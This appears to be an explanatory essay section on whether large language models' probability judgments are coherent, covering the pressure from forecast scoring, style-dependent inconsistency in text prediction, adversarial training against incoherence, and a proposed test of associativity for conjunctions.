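Exact tests have a different weakness, because they count even negligible errors as failures. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked four inequalities that link models' conditional probabilities to their probabilities for single statements. At most 0.206% of cases satisfied all four, but the tolerance was 10^−8, so the low figure is weak evidence of how incoherent the models were.

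### Does anything push models towards coherence?

Scoring forecasts against outcomes creates some pressure towards coherence, because an incoherent set of forecasts always has a more accurate coherent alternative. It also pushes models towards the ordinary probability scale, since a model that reported the squares of its probabilities would score badly. *Revealed Rationality* cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts. The model's forecasts also became more consistent with each other, though the training did not aim at consistency.

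But the pressure weakens as a model improves. A forecast 0.01 away from the best probability adds only 0.0001 to the expected squared error. Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100, while the average squared error ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would barely notice most of the difference in coherence.

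Learning to predict text can even work against coherence. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, considers a collection of texts, half of which assert a claim and half of which deny it. Suppose 80% of the texts that assert it are formal, and 80% of those that deny it are informal. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. An opponent trading with the model at these probabilities could ask informally and buy a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true for 20 pence, then ask formally and sell an identical ticket back for 80 pence, keeping 60 pence whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not help, because the model already predicts the texts perfectly.

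Dragonevskiy acknowledges that style is real evidence about what an author will write. So both probabilities are correct as predictions of text. They conflict only if a user reads them as the plausibility of the claim, which doesn't depend on how formally the user writes. A model can therefore reason correctly about text while its answers break the equivalence requirement for the claims themselves.

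Developers can also penalise incoherence directly. Dragonevskiy trained small models against an opponent that looked for profitable bets, and cut its profit from bets on statements and their negations about a hundredfold. But half of the runs produced uninformative answers, since a model can be coherent on negations by giving every statement a probability of one half. Adding a training term that rewarded matching the actual frequencies fixed this without loss of accuracy. However, a model with 7 billion parameters became almost perfectly coherent while being nearly certain about most items. These results come from one researcher's preprint, on models far smaller than the leading ones. The research organisation LawZero has proposed a larger system, called Scientist AI, whose training would also penalise inconsistent probabilities.

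Other kinds of training don't seem to produce coherence as a side effect. Matta and colleagues report that training on human ratings and step-by-step reasoning made models' confidence more useful but not coherent, though some of their evidence comes from doubtful tests of two-step questions.

Competition could remove incoherent models if they lost money or customers. Nobody could trade at the prices in the stock study, and a chatbot that gives inconsistent answers to two users usually loses nothing. A program that posted incoherent probabilities as prices in a real market would be more likely to lose money. No one appears to have studied whether competition removes incoherent systems.

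### The missing test of associativity

None of these studies tests whether a model's plausibilities for conjunctions follow any fixed function F. Both Potash and Matta et al. multiply the model's numbers, which assumes that F is multiplication on the scale the model reports. If the product doesn't match the model's number for the conjunction, the model may be using another F or none. Potash's models were almost exactly consistent on plain calculations, which is the closest these studies come to positive evidence, but the models may only have been applying the textbook method to numbers supplied in the prompt. Testing whether a model rates a conjunction as more plausible than one of its parts can detect some violations, but a model could pass and still lack a fixed F.

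A direct test wouldn't be difficult. A researcher could ask a model for the plausibilities of B, of A given B, and of "A and B", for thousands of pairs of propositions, then group the cases in which the first two numbers match. If the third number varied within a group by more than repetition and rounding could explain, no function F would determine it from the first two. Otherwise, the average third number in each group would estimate F's value there, whatever scale the model was using.

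She could then use the table to check associativity. Suppose it gave F(0.8, 0.5) = 0.45, F(0.45, 0.5) = 0.25, F(0.5, 0.5) = 0.3 and F(0.8, 0.3) = 0.28. Combining 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.25 with one grouping and 0.28 with the other. If the difference were larger than the errors in the table, no change of scale could turn the model's F into multiplication. No published study appears to have tested an AI system for associativity.
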